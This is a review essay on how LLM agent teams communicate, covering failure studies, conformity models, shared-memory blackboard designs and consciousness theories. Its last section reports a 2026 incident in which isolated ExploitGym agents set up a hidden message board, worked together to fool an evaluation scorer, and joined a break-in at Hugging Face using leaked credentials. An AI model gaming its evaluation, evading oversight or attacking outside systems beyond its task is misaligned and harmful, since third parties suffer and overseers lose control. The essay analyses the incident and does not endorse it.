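In HiddenBench the agents have to talk because each holds facts the others lack. Developers often build teams even when one agent could have all the information, hoping that several will do better by dividing the work and checking each other. A fair test gives the team and the single agent the same amount of computation, since a team of five that beats one agent may have done so only by using five times as much. *ToMAS* (2026) summarises earlier comparisons of this kind and finds that the simpler system generally wins. One strong alternative to a team is best-of-N sampling, in which a single model attempts the task several times and the system keeps the best attempt.

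Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured what the talking itself costs. They wrote 32 tasks that a single agent can usually solve, such as finding a path or satisfying a list of constraints, and ran each one in two ways. Either one copy of a model got the whole problem and one chance to revise its answer, or two copies got half each and could exchange up to 50 messages. The "collaboration tax" is the difference in average score:

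$$\text{tax} = s_{\text{solo}} - s_{\text{pair}}$$

For example, if the single agent scores 0.9 and the pair scores 0.6, the tax is 0.3. Sun and colleagues ran 11 models 50 times per task in each condition. The weakest models lost roughly half of their solo success when working in pairs. Stronger models lost less, but even the best lost some. Every model lost the most on spatial tasks. Two agents can describe the same map from different starting corners or with the axes in a different order, and one misread step makes the rest of the path wrong.

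The failed conversations had four common faults. Agents stated facts that neither had been given, did not ask for facts they lacked, did not combine their two halves of the information before answering, or accepted the partner's answer without working it out themselves. Adding one instruction to the prompt for each fault closed a substantial part of the gap. This suggests that the agents could reason well enough for the task and that text could carry the information they needed.

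This design can show the losses from working as a team but hardly any of the gains, because two agents that each have half the facts are unlikely to beat one agent that has them all. It also has little bearing on cases where nobody is allowed to combine the facts, as when two law firms each hold confidential documents, because no single agent could answer the question there.

### What goes wrong between agents

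In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied the problem by reading what agent teams had written. They collected 1,642 traces (full records of runs) from seven popular frameworks for building such teams. The frameworks failed on 41 to 86.7 per cent of their tasks.

Six experts read about 150 traces and listed what went wrong. Three of them then labelled small batches independently and revised the definitions until they largely agreed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). An OpenAI model labelled the full collection, with a kappa of 0.77 against the experts. The list has 14 failure modes in three classes: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the result.

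Misalignment here means that agents misjudge or disregard what the others know, say or are trying to do. It does not refer to an AI's values. *LumiMAS* (2025), which uses the same list, names five of the failure modes in this class: restarting a conversation and losing its context, drifting away from the task, withholding information, ignoring what another agent said, and acting against one's own stated reasoning.

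*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives the misalignment class a share of 32.3 per cent and adds a sixth mode, failing to ask for clarification, at 6.8 per cent. It presents these as results from its own runs, but its figure for disobeying the task specification is identical to Cemri and colleagues', so the shares may well be theirs. In Cemri and colleagues' paper, the five design modes add up to about 44 per cent, more than the misalignment class. The most common design mode is an agent repeating a step it has already done, which has little to do with communication.

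Du and colleagues cite this study for the claim that lossy communication is a primary cause of failure, but the study only partly supports it. In its example of withheld information, an agent in charge of a phone app knows which username format the app requires but doesn't tell the supervising agent. The supervisor doesn't ask, and the logins keep failing. The missing information was a few words long. In ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the staff of a software company, one agent could end a conversation before the "CEO" agent had agreed. When Cemri and colleagues gave the CEO the last word, the success rate rose by 9.4 per cent.

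Training agents to share more information has had modest effects so far. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied the same list of failures to three small models before and after such training. The share of conversations with coordination failures fell from 67.8 to 62.0 per cent, and design failures did not change.

Cemri and colleagues' traces come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation, in a sealed environment with its own documents and passwords, and could reach the others only by message.

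Many agents contacted nobody, even though they had a directory of their peers. Whether an agent wrote to a peer depended mainly on whether the task description said that a peer held the missing document. One agent on an antitrust case described an expert's report as "not provided", although a peer it had never contacted had the file. Leading agents also often submitted their work before replies arrived.

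Agents sometimes redid a peer's calculation, but in all the runs they never checked a peer's factual claim against the original document or website. False statements could therefore spread unchallenged, as when one agent wrongly reported that it had no web access and the others stopped trying. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that such a system is only as reliable as its least reliable member unless something outside the agents checks their claims. The final records also often no longer showed whose instructions had authorised an action. Written messages allow agents to name an author and question a claim, but these agents rarely did either.

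### Is agreement integration or copying?

Agents that pool facts badly can still come to agree easily. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli, 2025) reports experiments with a naming game, in which two members of a population meet, each picks a name from a list, and both score if the names match. Populations of language models settled on a shared name, even though they had no leader and each agent remembered only its own recent meetings. A population could also favour one name collectively when its agents showed no such preference individually.

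In a naming game any name will do as long as everyone uses it, so copying is a sensible strategy. Where one answer is right and the others are wrong, it can be harmful. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, built a mathematical model of when a discussion can rescue a group whose majority starts out wrong. An agent that disagrees with the majority it sees does one of two things:

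- With probability $c$ it withholds its view and states the majority's answer. It then adopts that answer privately with probability $a$.
- Otherwise it states its own view. It may then reconsider, with a probability of up to $\rho$ that rises with the share of dissent it sees, and ends up with the right answer with probability $r$.

Suppose nearly everyone is wrong. In each round, the small share of agents who are right is multiplied by

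$$\Lambda = 1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma, \qquad \gamma = \rho(2r-1)$$

The term $ca$ counts the agents that give in and come to believe the wrong answer. The term $(1-c)\gamma$ counts those that open dissent wins over, minus those that it puts off the right answer. The correct minority grows if $\Lambda$ is greater than 1, which requires $c$ to be below a critical rate:

$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

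With $a = 0.5$, $\rho = 1$ and $r = 0.8$, $\gamma$ is 0.6 and the critical rate is about 0.55. The correct minority grows by 27 per cent per round if agents withhold dissent 30 per cent of the time, and shrinks by 28 per cent per round if they withhold it 80 per cent of the time. The critical rate exists only when each agent sees at least three others. An agent that sees one other agent at a time never faces a majority, so letting every agent read everything can make a group easier to mislead.

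Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models by comparing what each agent told the group with its answer to a separate query it was told nobody would see. Groups gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate was above their critical rate, both on the researchers' own hidden-profile task and on HiddenBench. A medical benchmark showed the same pattern, and a fourth benchmark gave no clear result. Agents withheld less when asked to be honest and more when asked to value cohesion. Forcing agents to always state the majority's answer nearly eliminated the gain from discussion.

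Switching off a model's step-by-step reasoning made groups gain more from discussion. Reasoning models stated disagreement more often, but also adopted the majority's answer more readily and mostly shared evidence that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared more of the decisive clues with the group.

The measurements cannot distinguish persuasion by new evidence from conformity. An agent that changes its mind because a colleague has just revealed a decisive clue gives the same answer in public and in private, so it counts as having withheld dissent and then adopted the majority's view. The effect of the honesty instruction suggests that at least some of the agreement was conformity, since the instruction gave the agents no new clues.

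A unanimous vote by agents that have communicated is weak evidence by itself. Zhang and Emu cite an experiment that compared groups of agents that had communicated with matched groups that had not. Communication could make the agents' errors coincide, and a program that used the share of votes as a measure of confidence counted the resulting agreement as evidence. Five agents that have read one another's answers may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

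Agents that only copy one another can still form an integrated population, by the definition of integration used here. When such a population settles on a name, the choice depends on who met whom and what each had picked before, and nobody could predict it from one agent alone. The HiddenBench agents that choose East Town are different, because each already leaned towards a wrong answer based on the facts they all shared. They might well have voted the same way without exchanging any messages.

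An experimenter can tell these cases apart by changing one agent's private fact and rerunning the discussion. If the fire is not blocking the truck in the second run, a group that pooled its facts should reconsider the tunnel, while a group that merely agreed will give the same answer as before.

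## What does a shared memory or blackboard add to messages?

A message reaches only the agents its sender chose, and someone has to resend earlier messages to any agent that joins later. A shared store keeps what agents write where any of them can find it. Computer scientists developed one way of organising such a store, the blackboard, long before language models existed.

### From Hearsay-II to language models

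Hearsay-II was a speech-understanding program that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s. Speech is hard to decode in one pass, because a listener often needs the sentence to recognise a word and the words to recognise the sentence. The program therefore had separate specialists for sounds, words and grammar. Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, describe its three parts:

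- a blackboard, which held the current partial solutions in layers;
- the specialists, which watched the board and added to it when they could;
- a controller, which chose the next specialist according to what was on the board.

The specialists never sent messages to one another. One might post that a stretch of sound was "ship" or "chip", and the grammar specialist could then favour one of the two without any information about where the guesses came from. In *A blackboard architecture for control* (1985), Barbara Hayes-Roth applied the same idea to the controller, which chooses what to do next. That choice became a problem with its own blackboard and specialists, so a program could change its strategy halfway through.

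Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, rebuilt the design with language models as the specialists:

1. A model reads the question and invents several experts suited to it. Five standard agents join them: a planner, a critic, a cleaner that deletes redundant entries, a conflict-resolver that sends agents with contradictory entries to a private area to argue, and a decider.
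2. The controller, which is also a language model, reads the question, the board and a short description of each agent, and picks the agents that will act.
3. Each chosen agent receives the whole board as its prompt and adds its output. The agents have no other memory.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the decider judges that the board supports an answer, or until four rounds have passed. In the second case every agent answers, and the system picks the answer $a_i$ that is most similar to all the others:

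$$V(a_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \text{sim}(a_i, a_j)$$

Han and Zhang call the end of this process a consensus, but all agents agreed on only 29.4 per cent of problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH, compared with 89.8 per cent of the general-knowledge questions in MMLU.

The system averaged 81.7 per cent on six benchmarks. The best rival group of agents averaged 80.6 per cent, and a single Qwen model that reasoned step by step averaged 80.1. Nearly all of the system's gain over the single model came from GPQA, a set of hard science questions. On MATH, the single model beat the system (76.4 against 72.8 per cent), probably because many of the system's agents ran on a Llama model that was worse at mathematics. A group of only Qwen agents scored 78.6.

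On MATH, the blackboard system used 4.7 million tokens. The six other multi-agent systems used between 2.2 and 16.7 million, and all scored lower. Han and Zhang give no token count for the single model, so it is unclear what the group's small advantage cost. They did test what the controller contributes, by letting every agent decide for itself whether to respond:

| Benchmark | With controller | Without controller |
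|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.2%, 5.1m tokens | 85.5%, 18.8m tokens |
| GPQA | 54.0%, 3.0m tokens | 53.5%, 13.3m tokens |
| MATH | 72.6%, 4.7m tokens | 72.8%, 13.9m tokens |

The controller saved a lot of computation but barely changed accuracy, so some later designs drop it and keep only the shared store.

### Writing to nobody in particular

To send a message, an agent has to know who needs it. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents often failed to work this out and contacted nobody. With a shared store, an agent can write information without knowing who will read it.

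Salemi and colleagues used a blackboard to find data in large collections of files, one of which had more than 1,500. Each helper agent studies one group of files in advance. The main agent then posts a request, such as a description of the columns it needs, and any helper that judges it has something relevant replies. In one example, three of eight helpers replied, and together they covered every file the question required. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the blackboard system averaged 28.5 per cent on three benchmarks, compared with 24.0 for a version in which the main agent assigned jobs to named helpers. The blackboard system also cost about 1.8 times as much per question, so part of the gain may come from consulting more helpers.

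The helpers reply on a separate board that only the main agent can read, so they cannot influence one another. This protects against the conformity that harmed discussion groups, but the helpers also cannot build on each other's partial results the way the specialists in Hearsay-II did.

Agents can even coordinate through a store without knowing that anyone else uses it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a store that the prompt described as part of each agent's own workspace. Two of the agents had to report the product of two numbers, C_A and C_B, but one could work out only C_A and the other only C_B. In one run with GPT-6 Astra, these agents saved 39 and 34 under those names. Each then looked at the store again, noticed the name of the number it lacked, read the value and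 submitted the product, 1,326.

Abrahamsson and colleagues built two independent versions of the experiment. With a shared store, both agents got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. With private stores, they never did. Each agent responded to a trace that the other had left for its own use, which is a form of stigmergy, as seen in termites. OpenAI's agents did something similar on a far larger scale in July 2026, when they used a software cache as a message board.

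This kind of coordination depends on when agents check the workspace and whether they write to it. The prompt told agents to check their workspace again before submitting. Without that instruction, GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's entries in 1 of 50 runs instead of all 50, because they checked only at the start, when the workspace was still empty. Models also differed in whether they saved intermediate results. In 493 of the 501 runs where one agent's entry was visible to another, at least one agent read another's entry. As in HiddenBench, much of the difficulty was getting agents to write down what they knew.

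### When everyone can read everything

A store also changes how much each agent has to read. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided the data for 30 computing tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, among 2 to 100 agents. The agents could use directed messages, broadcasts or shared files. The table gives the average percentage of agents that reached the right answer.

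| Model | Directed messages | Broadcasts | Shared files |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.9 | 40.4 | 31.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3 | 14.4 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 10.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that shared files usually do worse than messages, and attribute this to the agents' reasoning about shared state. Their figures only partly support this conclusion, because directed messages beat shared files with all three models but broadcasts did so only with DeepSeek. All three were older open models, which did not always combine information correctly even when it was available to them.

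If every agent reads the whole store, its reading grows with the group. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, avoid this by making the store work like a small web. An agent publishes a finding with links to the earlier entries it relied on. Other agents search the store and get back a fixed maximum number of results. The ranking adds an entry's relevance, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a citation weight $s$, which rises each time a new entry cites it:

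$$s \leftarrow s + \alpha(1 - s)$$

The weight also decays over time, so entries that agents stop using sink in the ranking.

With a small Qwen model, increasing the number of agents from one to sixteen raised this system's score on a web-research benchmark from 38.1 to 65.3 per cent. On a test of finding contradictions in software manuals, its score rose from 4.1 to 29.4 per cent, while two systems that put the whole group's output into every agent's context never exceeded 7 per cent. The links and the search explain only part of the lead over agents working separately, since a single agent with its own private store did somewhat better than one without.

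### What happens after an author stops?

Suppose the testing agent from the earlier examples puts two entries in a shared store and then shuts down. It correctly recorded that the login test fails when the password field is empty, but it also recorded, wrongly, that the database cannot store passwords longer than 20 characters.

The repairing agent starts the next day. It uses the correct entry to fix the login page without repeating the test. It also believes the wrong entry, so it makes the page cut every password to 20 characters and records that it did this "because of the database limit". A third agent, which is writing the user manual, finds two entries that mention the limit. They look like independent evidence, although both come from the same mistake, so the agent tells customers to choose short passwords.

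With messages alone, the third agent might never have heard of the limit, but the repairing agent might have had to find the fault in the login page again. Shared memory keeps both the useful entry and the wrong one. Nobody can ask the testing agent what it meant, and deleting its wrong entry would not correct the second entry, the code or the manual.

Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, measured the benefit of persistence. Their coding agents, which have no controller, publish findings and failed attempts in a shared log and take jobs from a shared list. On ten long tasks, two agents were 1.54 times as fast as one when using GPT-6 Astra and 2.02 times as fast when using Claude Opus 5.5. These speedups fell to 1.09 and 1.03 when direct messages replaced the log. Accuracy with GPT-6 Astra also fell by three points, well within the variation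 of about 13 points between repeats.

Hiding which agent was working on what slowed the pair even more than going without the log did, making it slower than a single agent. Much of the benefit of a store may therefore come from knowing what others are currently doing, which is useful even if the record does not last.

A lasting record also helps when an agent fails. Qi and colleagues report that when a group lost one member, it did about as well as a healthy group with one fewer agent, because the lost agent's published work remained available.

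Mao and colleagues' system tries to limit the damage from wrong entries by having agents report faults. Nobody can edit an entry, so an agent that finds a fault adds a new entry describing when it occurs. Every agent is supposed to deal with open faults that affect its work before submitting. In 80.3 per cent of their work records, agents imported a newer version of a file they had already copied. Even so, accuracy on one benchmark was three to four points lower with four agents than with two. Mao and colleagues suggest that each agent relied more on parts its peers had built, so one defect could affect several submissions. The evidence for a real drop is weak, because the difference was much smaller than the variation between repeats with GPT-6 Astra and about as large as that variation with Claude Opus 5.5.

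In Qi and colleagues' store, every entry must explain what it took from each entry it cites. This would help in the password example, since an agent could trace the repairing agent's entry back to its only source. But a citation shows that an entry was used, not that it is correct. Suppose each citation closes a fifth of the gap between an entry's weight and 1. Ignoring decay, three citations give a wrong entry a weight of 0.49. If its relevance to a search is 0.6, the two add up to 1.09, which ranks it above an uncited correct entry with the maximum relevance of 1. Citing a mistake to correct it also raises the mistake's rank, although a reader who finds the mistake will normally see the correction listed with it.

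Deleting bad entries is another option. When Han and Zhang's cleaner could only mark redundant entries instead of removing them, scores fell by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *ARIADNE* that an early bad choice on a blackboard can dominate everything that follows. Their system for programming contests uses a tree search, so it can return to an earlier draft and try another approach while keeping the evidence from failed tests. In each of two contests with 13 problems, it solved seven within five attempts, compared with five for the best rival.

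### Simultaneous writing

Two messages sent at the same moment can both arrive, but when two agents write to the same place in a shared store at once, one may erase the other's work. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small models, lists such "race conditions" among the drawbacks of shared state. Suppose a file records that five bugs remain. Two agents read it, each fixes a different bug, and each writes "four", although only three bugs remain.

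In Abrahamsson and colleagues' example run, the two agents with self-contained tasks both saved an answer under the name "eighth_term", and the 77 from one overwrote the 52 from the other. When the agent that had saved 52 read the entry back, it decided that 77 was wrong and submitted its own answer. It could check the entry because it knew how to do the calculation. An agent that relied on the store for something it could not work out itself could not have made this check.

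The sample blackboard code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) resolves conflicts between entries by keeping the one with the higher confidence score. This method is only as reliable as the scores, and a model can be confidently wrong. An append-only store keeps every entry, but readers have to choose between contradictory ones.

Software projects offer larger tests, because many agents may need to change the same code. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) that its agents first coordinated through a shared file that an agent had to lock before changing it. Some agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Cursor then removed the locks and made a write fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but with no agent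 in charge, the agents avoided difficult tasks. Cursor eventually split the agents into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which carry them out.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini had sixteen agents with no hierarchy work on one repository, each in its own copy. An agent claimed a task by adding a file with the task's name, and the version-control program Git rejected a second claim to the same task. Before uploading its work, each agent merged the others' changes into its copy and resolved any conflicts. This worked until the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively one huge task. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler handle most of the kernel's files, so that different agents met different bugs.

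Mao and colleagues also give each agent its own workspace, and the command that copies in a peer's files will not overwrite changes it cannot account for. Each job on their shared list goes to the first agent that claims it. In one run, two agents began adjusting the same five measurements of an optical device. One saw the other's claim in the log, stopped its search and turned to a different part of the design. The shared store could prevent wasted work because it showed what an agent intended to do. Merging finished code would have revealed the overlap only after both agents had done the work.

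### Is a blackboard a global workspace?

Blackboard systems also influenced global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988). According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes at once, such as recognising faces and parsing sentences, and a person is unaware of most of them. The processes compete for access to a workspace with very little room. The brain broadcasts the winning content to the other processes, and that content is what the person is conscious of.

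In *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini turned the theory into conditions that a machine could meet. In outline, they require:

1. several modules that work in parallel;
2. a bottleneck, where the modules' outputs compete to enter a workspace, and where both the modules and the workspace's current contents influence which ones win;
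3. a workspace that maintains and manipulates its contents, partly to keep them coherent;
4. a broadcast of the results back to enough of the modules.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if global workspace theory is correct, consciousness depends on how a system organises information, and language agents already have much of the required organisation. Such an agent may have separate parts for perception, memory and planning that exchange text through a common working memory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that, if the theory is correct, some language agents are already conscious or could easily be made so.

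They were writing about single agents with several modules. Applying their conditions to a collective means treating each agent as a module, and none of the systems in this section clearly meets them. Han and Zhang's comes closest. It has many specialists, its cleaner and conflict-resolver manipulate what is on the board, and every chosen agent receives the board's full contents. But it lacks a proper bottleneck, because the controller selects only the agents, and everything they write goes onto the board, which can hold many entries at once.

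The other systems fall further short. Qi and colleagues' search results compete for a few places, but each agent searches for something different, so no single item wins and reaches the whole group. Salemi and colleagues' helpers send their replies only to the main agent. In Mao and colleagues' system, any agent can publish and each decides when to read, which makes information available without broadcasting it.

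A designer could add the missing bottleneck by letting agents bid for a single slot and sending the winning entry to everyone. Agents would have to wait for the slot, which might slow the collective. Adding the bottleneck would also not settle whether the collective was conscious. Supporters of integrated information theory, a rival account, hold that consciousness depends on the physical causes and effects within a system, so no arrangement of software is enough by itself. Even a supporter of global workspace theory might think the individual agents, with their own working memories, are better candidates for consciousness than the group.

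The four conditions also don't require the modules to have the same goal. Rival bidders in an auction could share a workspace that met all four, but their interests would conflict far too much for the group to resemble an organism.

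## What happened when isolated agents found a shared message board?

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software. Each agent in the benchmark gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a place where they could leave notes for one another, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

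*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The three researchers work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, and they relied on other AI agents to read most of the record. The case resembles a natural experiment because agents that nobody had intended to connect gained a shared store, but it has no control group. The transcripts cover agents that used the store, and those agents may have differed from the rest in other ways.

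### How the board grew

The agents could install software from an internal package repository called Artifactory. They all shared one copy of it and could see each other's activity there. After hours of work, one agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841, concluded that its task was impossible because the flaw it had to use could never reveal the flag. It had noticed that other agents were using the repository and that it could create folders there. Late on 8 July, it created a folder whose name was a request for ideas.

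Other agents saw the name and replied by creating their own folders. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning, an agent arrived with the same task and a much larger compute budget. It asked for the founder's notes, and the founder posted a compressed file of its findings so the newcomer could take over the research.

The successor became a major coordinator. While active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to the successor.

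Most of this work was research into cheating. The agents had quickly learned how to compute the flag without using the flaw. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had taken a shortcut, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI ran no such check, and any of them could have passed by submitting the flag. The founder passed this mistake to its successor along with the useful findings, just as the wrong entry about password lengths in the earlier example remained after its author was gone. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to get around the imagined check.

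On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them. Early the next day the same agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and another agent posted instructions for repeating it. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join the attack, mostly hoping that Hugging Face held clues about the scorer. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent took part. Many agents, including all the leading coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

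### Signs of cooperation

The agents developed rules for sharing things. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to block a proposal, or STOP to end an activity. It could also declare itself the "owner" of a shared resource.

Some agents followed these rules even when it was inconvenient. One team's repository had a file that only one agent, the file's owner, was supposed to edit. The file disappeared, and the owner did not respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the single-writer rule. It looked up what another agent had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown to give others time to veto the upload, and then uploaded the copy. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate for taking over and said it was holding off on its own writes.

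One agent's veto could also restrain another. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset from a hijacked account and asked the other agents on the board for consent. Another replied that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that objected was apparently the one that had found the way into Hugging Face's servers.

The strongest evidence of cooperation comes from experiments that endangered the agents running them. In some cases the result would appear only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running, so that agent could never use it. Other experiments could crash an agent permanently. One volunteer announced such a test and never reported back, and within about ten minutes other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several results that even a very long-lived single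 agent probably could not have. They also saw no free-riding, although a few agents kept to their own tasks.

The agents that made these sacrifices often had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left, and many volunteers had already seen the flag, which they believed would disqualify them whatever they did. In terms of Hamilton's rule, the helper gave up almost nothing while hundreds of others stood to benefit, so even a slight inclination to help could have been enough. One agent agreed to end its run with a very large budget remaining, but it also believed it was disqualified, and others had urged it to go ahead.

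### Signs of conflict and separateness

The agents still pursued their own tasks. The agent that first proposed gathering information after submission prepared such an experiment for its own run, but removed it minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its score too high.

The agent KAM1196A promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that KAM1196A was disqualified anyway and that the result could save hundreds of others. In its reasoning, KAM1196A was reluctant to give up its remaining budget but decided to keep its promise. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

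Agents also clashed over shared infrastructure. One agent discovered that someone had changed a set of files despite its HOLD, called the culprit reckless or malign, and began reversing the change. Another proposed a risky action, gave the other agents on the board about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered. A third considered keeping a method to itself for a while, partly to keep a rush of other agents from spoiling it.

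At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join it. Others had similar doubts, but these rarely changed what they did. One agent noted that breaking into outside systems was beyond the scope of its task, then continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

The agents' handling of identity bears on Levin's theory that cells merge when their signals carry no mark of origin. Anyone could post on the board under any name, and on 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. The agents responded by making authorship easier to prove, and by the end of that day 19 of them had published cryptographic keys and sent 429 signed messages between them. The scheme was not always effective, because at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Still, the agents added marks of origin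 as they became better organised, which is the reverse of what happens in the tissues Levin describes.

On Queller and Strassmann's chart, the group clearly ranks high on cooperation, at least for those few days. Its position on the conflict axis is harder to interpret. Each agent had its own task and score, so one agent's success took nothing away from another. Most of the recorded disputes were about who could touch a shared resource and when, or how much risk a volunteer should accept. The agents had so little to fight over that we cannot tell from this group whether a shared store would reduce conflict between agents with opposed interests.

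### How much did the channel carry?

Each message on the board was the name of a folder, so it had room for only a line or two of text, which agents packed with capitals, abbreviations and underscores. To send a file, an agent had to cut it into hundreds or thousands of pieces and create a folder for each one. Wijk and colleagues identified nearly 5,900 such files, whose pieces make up most of the board's 1.2 million entries.

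The pieces they reproduce are about 200 characters long. If that is typical, everything on the board came to roughly 240 megabytes, less than half the size of the KV cache that Qwen3-4B builds from some 3,800 tokens. About 13 megabytes of that was the 63,000 or so messages that were not files. A wider channel would have made it much easier to exchange files, but the agents formed teams, divided up work and redirected one another without one.

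Open access and persistence seem to have mattered more. The agent that posted the Hugging Face credentials did not need to know who could use them, and the founder's first request stayed on the board for any agent that came along later. The system sometimes reset an agent to an earlier state, which erased its recent memory but not its messages. After one reset, an agent found messages it could not remember sending.

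Agents that had played no part in the original events also used material on the board. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents running on a different internal model found material on 19 July that earlier agents had left in the repository, and used it to regain administrator access.

Open access made replies slow to find, because by the evening of 9 July the list of entries was 14 megabytes long. One agent created a mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, but no other agent used it. About five hours later a second agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and this time others copied it. The convention became part of the shared store, where agents could learn it by looking at what others had done.

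Persistence and open access alone were not enough to attract many agents to a message board. Some agents had started another board in the same repository about five hours before the main one. It was also persistent and open, but it attracted far fewer agents, and the founder of the main board did not know it existed. Wijk and colleagues do not explain why the main board attracted more agents.

Short messages may also have worked because the agents had so much in common. The founder's first request was cryptic, yet other agents immediately understood it and many similar messages. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents had an implicit shared context because they ran on the same or similar models and were doing similar tasks. If so, some of the board's apparent effect may be due to that similarity.

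### Training, goals and impossible tasks

Common training is the most serious rival explanation. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI also says that it deliberately lets agents delegate work and communicate in some training samples.

The model may have had practice with message boards. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began writing their own. According to OpenAI's technical report, the research model was in training while this unintended board existed, so training may have rewarded it for using the board.

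The agents' behavior after a wipe supports this explanation. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the repository with a fresh copy, which erased every earlier message. It restarted the evaluations on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents had begun posting messages again by a different method. They could not have learned the habit from old messages, so they must have either brought it with them from training or reinvented it quickly.

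A shared goal could also explain much of the cooperation. A general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task, so many of them had a selfish reason to join in. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasons 100 agents had for joining the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason, and the investigators did not check the labels in detail.

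| Reason for joining the attack | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work, or it was part of a division of labour | 25 |
| To reset the program under attack | 25 |
| To help peers or the collective | 21 |

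Almost all the agents expected to learn something useful for their own tasks, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. But the board partly created that goal, because newcomers learned there that others had already computed the flag and that the scorer would supposedly reject it. This turned many separate problems into a shared one.

The tasks also gave the agents a reason to work together. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that 198 of the 989 tasks had not been solved by any model before the incident, and that these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An agent with a solvable task had little reason to look for help. Agents that could not succeed honestly also risked little by cooperating.

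These three explanations account well for why agents were willing to cheat and to help each other. Agents could also misuse someone else's credentials without the board. During training in May, an agent that had failed to find a missing file used an exposed Hugging Face credential to continue its search.

The rival explanations account for the timing much less well. The agents had the same training, similar goals and similar tasks on 10 July as on 11 July, but by then one of them had found a way in and others could read about it. The share of agents taking part then rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. Without a channel, each agent would have had to find the way in for itself. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* also reports that the board altered the reasoning of some agents and made them more likely to take risks such as breaking into third-party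 servers.

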